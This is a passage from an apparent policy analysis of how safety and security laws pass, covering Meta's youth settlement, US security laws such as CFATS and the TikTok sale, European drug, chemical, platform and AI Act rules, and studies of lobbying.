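Meanwhile, lawsuits have won more than legislation. In August 2026, a week into a trial, Meta agreed to settle with a bipartisan group of 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Lau and colleagues report that the company would pay up to $17.1 billion, most of it for youth mental health and online safety programs. Minors would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. An outside auditor would check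 compliance annually for five years. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval at the end of August. In a separate case, a New Mexico judge ordered similar changes and brought Meta's total bill there to $942 million.

About $5.3 billion of the settlement depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap accepting comparable limits and paying a matching sum, and Meta publicly urged them to join. Meta has an obvious reason to want its rivals limited too, because it must now limit teenagers' use of its own apps. The settlement could therefore turn KOSA's strongest opponent into a firm that gains from a uniform rule, as installing airbags early did for carmakers before the 1991 mandate. There was no sign of this by the end of August, when Meta had agreed to the limits but not to a federal duty of care. Congress also has little time left to pass KOSA, because bills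 that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

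## Laws passed on national security grounds

Bereaved parents and state attorneys general led the campaigns for the internet laws, but generals, intelligence officials and legislators on the homeland security committees usually make the case for rules meant to prevent attacks by terrorists or foreign governments. They can warn with authority about disasters that have not happened yet, which drug and car regulators can rarely do. Six measures that Congress approved between 1996 and 2024, and one prominent failure, show how much those warnings can influence legislation.

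| Measure | Trigger | Main votes | Affected domestic organizations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on shipping dangerous biological agents, 1996 | Mail-order plague bacteria; Oklahoma City bombing | Senate 91–8, House 293–133 | Little organized opposition | Part of the 2002 program |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | The treaty was about to take effect | Senate 74–26 | Chemical makers in favor | In force |
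| Registration of laboratories holding such agents, 2002 | Anthrax letters of 2001 | House 425–1, Senate 98–0 | Scientists' main society in favor | In force |
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, 2006 | September 11 attacks | House 412–6, Senate voice vote | Accepted it after winning limits | Lapsed in July 2023 |
| Cybersecurity Act, 2012 | Officials' warnings | Senate 52–46 and 51–47, with 60 needed | Main business groups opposed | Never passed |
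| Cyber incident reporting, 2022 | Ransomware; Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Senate 68–31 | Accepted it after winning limits | Final rule pending |
| Forced sale of TikTok, 2024 | Fear of Chinese influence and spying | House 360–58, Senate 79–18 | Rivals stood to gain | New owners since January 2026 |

Four of these measures passed inside larger bills on crime, federal spending or foreign aid, so the vote counts are weak evidence of how popular the measures themselves were.

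### Germs and chemical weapons

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from a Maryland supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud over the order. An antiterrorism law passed the next year required laboratories to register before shipping or receiving the most dangerous agents, but a laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped it did not have to report it.

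In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news offices and two senators, and five people died. The FBI had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. A 2002 law, which has no expiry date, made every holder register, accept inspections and submit its staff to FBI checks. The American Society for Microbiology supported registration but wanted health officials to run it. Most of the holders were universities and public laboratories, so the law threatened few companies' products.

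The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but it also makes ordinary chemical companies declare certain substances and admit international inspectors. The Chemical Manufacturers Association still helped negotiate it and lobbied for it. The association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, because members would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

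Despite industry support, the Clinton administration had the Chemical Weapons Convention pulled from the Senate floor in September 1996 after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against it. The serving military chiefs favored the treaty, but three former defense secretaries testified against it the following spring. By then the election was over, and the treaty would take effect on April 29 with or without the United States. The administration accepted 28 conditions and agreed to reorganize the foreign policy agencies, as the treaty's leading opponent, Senator Jesse Helms, wanted. Helms still voted no, but the treaty got seven votes more than it needed.

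### Chemical plants after September 11

The same trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, led the opposition to the first bill on protecting chemical plants from terrorists, which Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced in October 2001. Under the bill, the EPA would have required plants to assess their weaknesses and, in some cases, adopt "inherently safer technology", meaning less dangerous chemicals or processes, so that there is less to attack. The agency estimated that a release from any of 125 plants could endanger at least a million people. A Senate committee approved the bill 19 to 0 in July 2002, according to EHS Today's *Senate Committee Approves Chemical Safety Bill* (2002).

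More than two dozen trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, then spent the August recess lobbying against the bill, arguing that the industry's own security code would work faster and that the EPA was the wrong agency. *Chemical Reaction* (2003), a report by the campaign group Common Cause, stresses that the council and its members had given more than $50 million to parties and candidates since 1995. But six of the committee's Republicans came out against the bill in September, and one of them, James Inhofe, had voted for it only on the understanding that negotiations would continue. The unanimous vote therefore overstated the bill's support. Environmental and public health groups and the United Steelworkers backed the bill, but it never reached the floor.

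Later bills gave the job to the new Department of Homeland Security, which removed one objection. The dispute over safer technology lasted until 2006. That June a Senate committee rejected a safer-technology requirement 11 to 5, Inhofe told a Senate hearing the following week. In the autumn, shortly before an election, Congress and the department agreed on a page and a half of text in a spending bill. Writing in The Federal Lawyer (2008), the lawyer James Conrad, a skeptic of safer-technology mandates, attributes the deal to members' fear of facing voters without having acted and to doubt about who would control the next Congress.

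The department could fine a high-risk plant or order it to close, but it could not reject a security plan for lacking a particular measure, so it could not require safer chemicals. *Chemical Facility Security* (Shea and Tatelman, 2008) notes that the law also exempted water plants, kept security information from the public, and let only the secretary of homeland security sue to enforce it. The law expired after three years. According to Conrad, the committees responsible for the subject demanded the expiry date in return for letting the deal bypass them.

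Congress renewed the program, which covered about 3,200 facilities, four times, and the industry came to like it. HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* quotes Brian Harrell, a former official of the agency that ran the program, who said chemical companies loved it because "the standards never mature" and hardly anyone paid a fine. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. The next day Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to a quick vote, and the program expired on July 27.

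The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes Paul telling the Senate that the rules created barriers to entry for firms that could not afford to comply, an argument similar to Stigler's. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* quotes his prediction that "nobody will notice". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which had fought Corzine's bill, wrote to senators asking them to restore the program.

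Facility owners noticed at least one loss when the program lapsed. Companies cannot search the government's terrorist watchlist themselves, and the program had done it for them. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that owners considered losing these searches their most serious problem since the lapse. GAO's *Chemical Security* also found that federal staff working on the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. About 89 million people live or work near a high-risk plant.

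### Cybersecurity standards and incident reports

In 2012 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins tried to pass a bill setting security standards for the computer networks that run power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Senior military officers supported it. General Keith Alexander, the head of the National Security Agency, said that sharing information about threats was not enough without standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *NSA Director Says Security Standards Are Necessary for Critical Cyber Networks*. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for minimum standards in a letter, according to Next TV's *Joint Chiefs Chair Says Cybersecurity Legislation a Must*.

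The sponsors could not find 60 votes for mandatory standards, so they made the standards voluntary and offered some protection from lawsuits to companies that adopted them. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, calling the voluntary program a "springboard" to federal regulation, as Lardner (2012) reported in *US Senate fails to approve cybersecurity measure*. The Business Roundtable (2012), which represents chief executives, also feared that the standards could become mandatory. The technology industry's trade group regretted the bill's defeat, but the owners of pipelines and power plants would have borne most of the burden.

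The vote to end debate failed in August. Two weeks later a virus wiped 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and that autumn attackers disrupted the websites of large American banks for weeks. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Lieberman and Senator Dianne Feinstein recounted these events in the November debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012). Feinstein said she had asked the Chamber for its own wording on legal protection and never received any. The bill then got one vote fewer than in August. The attacks did no lasting physical damage in the United States, so they are a weak test of what a focusing event can do. But military leaders' warnings were not enough to overcome business opposition. President Obama issued an executive order in 2013 that led to voluntary standards.

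Congress later passed the part that business wanted, a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. This law also has an expiry date, and a temporary measure extends its protections until December 11. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend them to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

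Congress passed a mandatory rule only after a worse set of attacks. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds, and in 2021 ransomware shut the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. Senators proposed that companies report such attacks within 24 hours or pay fines. Industry groups asked for 72 hours and no fines, and largely got both. The law also exempted reports from public-records laws and barred lawsuits against companies based on their reports.

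Even so, negotiators left the measure out of the December 2021 defense bill after a late dispute over which firms would have to report ransom payments. The Senate passed it without objection on March 1, 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Congress added it to a spending law that month. The Justice Department and the FBI objected because companies would report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) instead of to them, but Congress had met most of business's demands by then and passed the measure anyway.

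The duty does not yet bind any private company. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House a year later. It was still there on November 10, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Many commenters on CISA's proposal had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden.

### TikTok

The TikTok law is the least like a safety standard because it governs who may own the app rather than how the app works. Officials feared that China's government could make ByteDance, the Chinese parent company, hand over data on 170 million American users or change what they saw. A broader 2023 bill, the RESTRICT Act, would have let the Commerce Department restrict many kinds of technology from hostile countries. It stalled after critics in both parties said it gave the executive branch too much power.

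The 2024 bill named TikTok and ByteDance. Two days after it was introduced, a House committee approved it 50 to 0 following a classified briefing, and the full House passed it six days later. TikTok had urged its users to call Congress, as the websites had in 2012, but the volume of calls seems to have confirmed members' fears about the app's influence. House leaders then attached the bill to military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. American competitors had no reason to object, and *The Washington Post* had reported in 2022 that Meta paid a consulting firm to turn the public against TikTok.

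ByteDance had until January 19, 2025, to sell, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days earlier. TikTok went dark for less than a day. President Trump, who had once tried to ban the app, then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he repeatedly extended the delay. In January 2026 a new company took over the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 percent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. The new company licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on American data. Some members of Congress doubted that this arrangement satisfied the law, which forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm.

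### Speed, secrecy and short lives

Security laws can pass very quickly once the text is settled, because members of both parties want to be seen acting and leaders can add the text to a bill that has to pass. Settling the text can take years, as it did for the chemical plant law, which took five.

Secrecy helps because officials can persuade members of Congress in closed briefings without proving their case in public, and companies share information more readily if competitors and plaintiffs will never see it. But people living near a chemical plant could not read its security plan, so they had little way of knowing what they lost when the program lapsed in 2023. The complaints came mainly from trade associations, Democrats on the committee and the union representing the inspectors. The environmental groups and the Steelworkers had wanted safer chemicals in 2006 and did not get them, which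 probably gave them less reason to defend the program.

People outside the government also had no way to enforce these laws. An insurer could sue when the government dropped its airbag rule, but only the attorney general can enforce the TikTok law, so a president who disliked it could suspend it for a year.

Expiry dates add to the weakness, because opponents only have to block a renewal. The choice of expiry date also matters. The House's 2023 renewal bill originally ran to September 30, 2025, when Congress usually has to pass a spending bill that could carry a further extension. A committee moved the date to July, as the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2023) pointed out. The biological agent program, which never had to be renewed, has lasted 24 years.

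### Do domestic firms have to agree?

These cases mostly support the claim that security laws pass easily only when domestic firms accept them or the target is foreign. The chemical industry is the best evidence, because the same association took different positions on different rules. It supported a treaty that protected its exports, stopped a bill that might have required changes to its production methods, and later accepted a law that addressed the same danger without that requirement. None of the seven measures became law against determined opposition from a large domestic industry.

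The claim describes a necessary condition for passage, not a sufficient one. Chemical makers supported ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996 and renewing the chemical plant security program in 2023, and lost both times. The RESTRICT Act was aimed at foreign companies and still failed. Companies' acceptance also depends heavily on a bill's text, so they may have accepted a law only because Congress had already removed what they disliked.

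There is at least one exception. In November 2001, less than ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress put federal employees in charge of screening airline passengers. The House vote was 410 to 9, and private screening companies lost most of their business. But those companies were unpopular and had few allies, and the airlines that hired them were glad to hand over the job. Corzine's bill did not reach the Senate floor even after the same attacks, because chemical makers had far more allies there.

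## The same hazards in Europe: drugs, chemicals, online platforms and AI

Every case so far comes from the United States, so they can't show how much a law depends on the hazard and how much on Congress, where opponents have many chances to block a bill. European countries faced many of the same hazards with different parties, lobbies and legislatures. In Britain and Germany the government usually has a majority in parliament, so a safety bill it wants will normally pass. In the European Union (EU), the European Commission proposes a law, and both an elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member governments vote, must approve it. On most subjects no single government can veto a law.

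The comparison covers only a few places, which differ in many ways at once and copy one another. In 1975, for example, seven members of the West German parliament visited the FDA while working on their own drug law. Similar laws in two countries may therefore reflect borrowing more than similar coalitions.

### Thalidomide in Britain and West Germany

Among the United States, Britain and West Germany, the countries with more thalidomide victims passed drug safety laws later. Time magazine counted fewer than 20 victims in the United States, more than 1,000 affected babies in Britain, and at least 3,184 surviving children in West Germany, where as many again had died. Congress passed its law in 1962, Britain in 1968 and West Germany in 1976.

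Britain began with a voluntary scheme. From the start of 1964, a Committee on Safety of Drugs, chaired by Sir Derrick Dunlop, reviewed companies' safety data and collected reports of side effects. Drug makers, doctors and pharmacists supported the scheme, which made a statute less urgent. Britain never held a public inquiry into thalidomide, according to Social Audit, a consumer research group.

Kenneth Robinson, the Labour health minister, introduced a bill in 1968 that required a license for each new medicine, based on its safety, quality and efficacy. He told Parliament that legislation had been "gestating for a good 10 years" (Hansard, *Medicines Bill*). Dunlop's committee had asked for a legal basis, although it said the lack of one had not hampered its work because manufacturers cooperated.

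The bill gave the industry several assurances. Ministers could not refuse a license because of a drug's price, the issue that had started Kefauver's campaign in Washington. They had to consult an expert committee before refusing one on safety grounds, and the company could then take its case to a Medicines Commission. Companies automatically got licenses for products already on sale. The Conservative spokesman, Maurice Macmillan, attacked the inspectors' powers to enter premises but called the bill's purpose admirable and said he would vote for it, though unhappily. When another member warned that licensing might cost Britain export business, the government added a clause postponing the rules for exports (Hansard (1968)).

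West Germany's first drug law took effect in August 1961, a few months before the maker withdrew thalidomide. Companies only had to register a drug, and the federal health office had to accept any application that met formal criteria. In 1964 parliament told manufacturers to test new ingredients carefully and restricted those ingredients to prescription for three years. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) describes a government friendly to the world's second-largest drug industry and a system that left much of the oversight to the medical profession.

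The industry's interests then changed. Ingeborg Simon, in *Das 2. Arzneimittelgesetz*, a critical account from the late 1970s, notes that West Germany had become the world's largest drug exporter in 1968 and that its weak law was a handicap in countries with stricter laws. A 1965 European directive also obliged the government to act. Deaths linked to the appetite suppressant Menocil revived public criticism, and in 1969 the Social Democrats took over the government. Their 1972 bill had the industry association's approval and a good chance of passing, but an early election ended it. The opposition Christian Democrats introduced a bill in 1973.

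By the time the government tried again in 1975, both main parties wanted a law. Sayn-Wittgenstein-Hohenstein and Egert's committee report, *Bericht des Ausschusses für Jugend, Familie und Gesundheit* (1976), records seven hearings with 115 witnesses. The fiercest opponents of the efficacy requirement were makers of homeopathic, herbal and other natural remedies, few of whom could have proved that their products worked. They campaigned alongside sympathetic doctors and citizens' groups.

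The committee warned that if the state had to prove a drug useless, the efficacy requirement would disappear in practice. Simon argues that a late change to the text did almost exactly that, because it treated efficacy as lacking only if the drug certainly produced no therapeutic results. Unions failed to get the test data assessed by experts independent of the drug companies. The companies lost on liability, since the law made them pay for injuries even when they were not at fault. They called this unconstitutional, but insurers that had earlier been unwilling to cover the risk offered cover of up to 200 million marks. Both chambers passed the law unanimously in June 1976.

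| | United States | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 1962 | 1968 | 1976 |
| **Drug makers' position** | Gave way on safety after winning on prices | Already supported a voluntary scheme | Wanted approval that foreign buyers would respect, but fought liability |
| **Drugs already on sale** | FDA reviewed their efficacy | Automatic licenses, then a review from 1975 to 1990 | Could stay for at least 12 years without proof of efficacy |

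The thalidomide disaster put drug safety on the agenda in all three countries, but it explains little about when each passed its law. Congress already had a bill that the Kelsey story could revive. The two European governments moved at a pace their industries accepted, and the German industry came to accept a law partly because of rules in its export markets. The evidence for this export argument comes from Simon, who was hostile to the drug companies and had no reason to flatter them, but the companies' own letters would be stronger evidence.

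### REACH and the chemical industry

Europe's older chemical rules had the same fault as the American law of 1976. Authorities had to show that an existing chemical was harmful before restricting it, which critics called "paralysis by analysis", as Hey, Jacob and Volkery recount. The EU regulation of 2006 known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) moved the burden of proof to industry. Companies must register safety data on any chemical they make or import in quantities of a ton or more a year, or stop selling it. This rule covers about 30,000 substances. Companies also need permission for each use of the most dangerous chemicals.

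Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland pressed for new rules on chemicals in the late 1990s. Margot Wallström, a Swedish Social Democrat and the EU's environment commissioner, led the work in Brussels. INSEAD's *Strong Industry, Safe and Healthy Environment* (2006), a business-school case study, attributes the proposal to pressure from environmental groups, scientists and perceived public opinion. The environmental group WWF tested the blood of Wallström and members of the European Parliament and published a list of the industrial chemicals it found.

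Unions were divided over REACH. The European Trade Union Confederation supported it because workers have the most contact with chemicals. Germany's chemical workers' union sided with the employers and warned of lost jobs. A study for German industry predicted that the country could lose 2.35 million jobs in the worst case, similar to the two million that American plastics consultants had predicted from vinyl chloride regulation. The Commission put the total cost at €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion over more than a decade.

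Manufacturers lobbied national governments as well as Brussels. In March 2003 the heads of government asked their competitiveness ministers to get involved in chemicals regulation, which environment ministers had led, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying. That September Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder wrote to the Commission's president to object (European Sources Online's *EU chemicals row set to be trial of strength*, 2003). Chirac was a conservative, Blair led a Labour government, and Schröder was a Social Democrat governing with the Greens, so party was a poor guide to who objected. All three countries had large chemical industries. A few weeks later the Commission published a reduced proposal. Leblond's *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation* (2003) attributes the reductions to industry lobbying and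 the three leaders. Dow, Bayer and the European trade association denied trying to kill the law, according to CorpWatch.

The American government joined in. In a June 2001 document, officials reported consulting American chemical and plastics associations about the plan (Multinational Monitor). In March 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell told American embassies to object to REACH as "costly, burdensome, and complex", according to *The Chemical Industry, the Bush Administration*, a report by congressional staff for Henry Waxman, a Democratic critic of the administration. A trade official also asked the industry to supply the arguments the administration would use. The head of the American Chemistry Council did not deny this, and said that its members would be "mad as hell" if the government did not lobby for them (Common Dreams, 2003). The effect of the American campaign is hard to isolate,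 because European leaders had their own reasons to object.

Parliament and the Council weakened the proposal further. They cut the data required for most chemicals sold in small quantities, and let companies keep using some hazardous chemicals if they could control the risk, even where a safer substitute existed. But REACH kept the rule that a company may not sell a chemical without safety data, a rule Congress had given up in 1976. Parliament approved the final text 529 to 98 in December 2006.

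Procedure probably helped, because a Commission proposal does not lapse when a parliamentary term ends. Opponents therefore could not win by waiting for the term to end, as opponents in the United States often do. For most companies, narrowing the law was more realistic than stopping it.

### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 contains several measures that Congress has discussed for years without enacting. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide revenue.

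Supporters of the EU's Digital Services Act included the main center-right, liberal and social-democratic groups in Parliament, along with consumer organizations. Many digital-rights groups also backed its central bargain. The act kept the rule that a platform is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about, and it barred governments from making platforms monitor everything users post. In the United States, digital-rights groups fought the Kids Online Safety Act.

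Online platforms had a reason to accept a single European law, the Digital Services Act, rather than separate national ones. Germany had required them since 2017 to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours, and France passed a similar law in 2020, although its constitutional court struck down most of it. Google and Facebook endorsed common rules in public while lobbying hard over the text. Members of the European Parliament who wanted to ban advertising based on tracking settled for a ban on targeting ads at minors or using sensitive data such as religion. Parliament passed the act 539 to 54.

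The British coalition looked more like the American one. Ian Russell, whose 14-year-old daughter Molly took her own life in 2017 after seeing large amounts of online material about self-harm, became the best-known campaigner, and children's charities such as the NSPCC supplied staff and research. In 2019 a Conservative government proposed the law that became the Online Safety Act, and Labour wanted it to go further. It still took four years to pass, under four prime ministers.

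Conservatives who feared censorship objected to a duty in Britain's Online Safety Bill that covered material that was legal but harmful to adults, much as House Republicans later objected to KOSA's duty of care. Ministers removed that duty in November 2022 and kept the duties to protect children. Two months later, nearly 50 Conservative MPs who wanted a stricter bill won criminal penalties for some senior managers. WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave Britain over a power to make them scan private messages. The government kept the power but said it would not use it until suitable technology existed. The bill became law in October 2023.

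The free-speech objection changed the bill in Britain, while in Washington it helped keep KOSA off the House floor. British ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable and could bring an amended text back. European courts also allow more regulation of what people publish than the American courts that blocked part of California's design code. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered more.

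Most of the first 19 services that the Commission placed under the strictest rules were American. As with TikTok in Washington, few large domestic firms objected.

### General-purpose models in the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it targeted risky uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and largely ignored the underlying models. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by June 2023 Parliament had added duties for the makers of what it called foundation models.

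OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had lobbied to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category and to place the duties on whoever used a system for a risky purpose. More than 150 European executives, including the heads of Siemens and Renault, signed a letter warning that Parliament's version would hurt competitiveness. Consumer and digital-rights groups took the other side, as did authors and artists who wanted to know what data the models had learned from, and AI safety organizations such as the Future of Life Institute. An association of smaller European technology firms also wanted duties on model makers, because otherwise a small company building a product on someone else's model would have to vouch for a system it could not inspect.

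The negotiations nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for the models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Germany had Aleph Alpha, and France had Mistral, a promising developer whose co-founders and advisers included Cédric O, a former digital minister. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) notes that member governments had been reluctant to put obligations on frontier developers from the start.

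The three governments represented about 47 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent, so they were one country short. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and both sides had an incentive to finish before the European elections of June 2024. They reached a deal on December 8, after three days of talks.

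All makers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. Makers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations must also evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can add smaller models to this group. In return, the governments got exemptions for many open-source models and left the details to a voluntary code of practice. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024. Weeks later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed those who had defended the company as Europe's independent champion.

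The dispute then moved to the code, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The hardest argument was over mandatory testing by third parties, which companies said went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, said companies should not "grade their own homework". The final version, published in July 2025, requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified experts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

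That month dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the act. The Commission let the duties on general-purpose models take effect on August 2, 2025, but in November it proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The following spring, the member governments and Parliament backed a delay that left the duties on frontier models in place.

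The frontier rules probably survived because they bind few companies and resemble what those companies already did, whereas the high-risk rules would reach banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state. The act still covers far more models than American state laws, which mostly apply only from 10^26 operations. According to CSIS, Epoch AI tracked about 18 models above the European threshold in May 2026, and only three above the American one.

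### Why Europe became stricter, and whether it did

David Vogel, the political scientist who wrote about the drug lag, argues that American rules were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990 and that the pattern then reversed. He summarized the causes in The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012):

- Public alarm grew in Europe, while Americans became more satisfied with the rules they had.
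- American regulation became a partisan issue in the mid-1990s. In Europe, center-right politicians went on supporting strict rules, and EU leaders tied them to the expansion of the single market.
- American agencies increasingly had to justify new rules with formal risk assessments. Europeans adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a technology while its dangers are still uncertain.

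The second cause fits the cases above best. The Digital Services Act spared companies a set of conflicting national laws, and a Conservative government wrote the British act. It fits American chemical law less well, since Congress passed the Lautenberg Act almost unanimously in 2016.

*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) replies that there was no general reversal to explain, and argues that the prominent cases Vogel chose are misleading. The group compared how early and how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated 100 representative risks between 1970 and 2004. The two were equally precautionary throughout on a third of the risks, and one was consistently stricter on about a fifth. Among the rest, slightly more risks moved toward greater European precaution than toward greater American precaution. The two sides traded places on only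 5 percent. Europe became stricter on genetically modified food, for instance, and the United States on smoking and fine particles in the air.

Wiener and colleagues also object to the third cause. Presidents Carter and Reagan had already required agencies to analyze the effects of their rules, so the practice cannot explain a change around 1990. The EU adopted it too, from 2001.

Their sample is the better evidence on whether Europe became stricter in general, but it ends before REACH and the internet laws and weights minor and major risks equally. A country could match another on most of 100 risks and still be far stricter on the few whose regulation resembles a frontier AI law.

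### Did European rules change American firms' positions?

Vogel says European rules reached the United States in two ways. States such as California copied them, and global companies adopted European standards for everything they sold. Neither necessarily makes a company support a law at home. Vogel suggests that both may have reduced public pressure for federal rules, since they provided some of the protection without Congress acting.

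Chemicals are the clearest case of an industry changing its position. The American Chemistry Council fought REACH until it passed, but within three years it was asking for a new American chemicals law. REACH was at most one cause of this change, alongside the state bans and worried retailers that Denison credits.

Online platforms changed much less. The Digital Services Act requires Meta to assess risks and hire auditors in Europe, but the company has kept fighting a federal duty of care in the United States. A platform can offer different settings in each country, so complying with the British act does not make an American one cheap to comply with. The Trump administration has treated the European law as an attack on American companies. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million under that law, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most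 associated with it, from entering the United States.

CSIS doubts that the EU exported its AI rules at all. It points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order set a computing threshold that European negotiators then used as a benchmark, and that the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before he helped write the European code. But the code seems to have affected what at least one company asked for, since in August 2025 OpenAI urged California's governor to treat developers that had signed it as complying with the state's own requirements. Unlike a social media app, a frontier model is usually the same product everywhere, and a company that has already written a safety framework for the EU can publish much of the same document in California.

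## What large samples of bills and lobbying show

Historians write about bills that passed and a few famous failures, such as SOPA or the cybersecurity bill of 2012, but most bills fail without anyone writing about them. An alliance of unlikely partners may seem to explain several famous laws and still be just as common among forgotten bills that failed. Some political scientists have therefore collected hundreds or thousands of bills and disputes, recorded who took which side, and counted how many made progress.

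### Most attempts at change fail

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the greatest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 people, sorted the participants into 214 "sides" that each wanted the same outcome, and followed every issue for about four years.

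Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on six in ten after four. When it did change, the change was usually large. Two thirds of the campaigns were already at least two years old when the interviews began, so the five years Congress spent on the 1938 drug law were not unusual.

The richer side won 45 to 56 percent of the time, depending on which resource was measured, such as lobbying budgets or campaign contributions. Money could still have mattered, because rich and poor organizations often worked on the same side, and well-funded campaigns for change tended to draw well-funded opponents. One side had a large resource advantage on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of these and won six. Those seeking change had it on the other twelve, and policy changed on five.

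The president mattered more than money. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. The 29 percent figure rests on only twelve issues, but it fits the history of the 1970 workplace safety law, which passed once Nixon also wanted such a law.

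Unions and business took opposite sides on eleven issues, and business won nine of them. Coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations did better against business, winning seven of sixteen. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Lobbying against a bill predicted its fate better than lobbying for it, according to Butler and Miller (2022) in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*. They used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which require organizations to report which bills they lobby on and which side they take, so they could study ordinary bills as well as prominent ones. According to Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, these records covered more than 26,000 bills, and a bill was less likely to leave committee when at least half of the lobbyists opposed it, even if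 others supported it.

Butler and Miller found no sign that lobbying changed how committee members voted, but it did predict which bills got onto the agenda. Before 1906, opponents of the food and drug bills likewise won by keeping them from reaching a recorded vote.

### Counting the interests behind a bill

Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, asked what kind of support gets a bill past a congressional committee. Committee chairs have time for only a few of the bills referred to them and prefer ones that can pass. A bill's list of supporters helps them judge its chances. Legislators listen to groups that matter in their own districts, so supporters from many industries and causes can reach more legislators than the same number from one industry.

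The idea builds on Robin Phinney's study of the 1990s welfare reforms, in which charities for the poor worked with richer partners. In Lorenz's summary, Phinney argues that different kinds of partners bring different skills and contacts, and that legislators take such alliances seriously because they are hard to hold together. Phinney also found that varied coalitions tend to form when an issue is prominent, its effects are uncertain and the contest is close.

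To test this, Lorenz used records from MapLight, a nonpartisan organization that collects groups' positions on bills from news stories, websites and letters to Congress. He excluded routine spending and renewal bills, which left 4,757 bills from 2005 to 2014. Each group had a code for one of 430 industries and causes. He defined interest diversity as the number of different codes on one side of a bill, so three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, a health insurer and a patients' group count as three. He then subtracted the opponents' diversity from the supporters'.

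A bill with net diversity one standard deviation above the average had about 18 more interests on its side than a bill one standard deviation below. With everything else at its average, this difference raised by 9.3 percent the chance that a committee would hold a session to amend the bill or send it to the floor. The model's coefficients imply that this means 9.3 percentage points, from a starting chance of about one in five.

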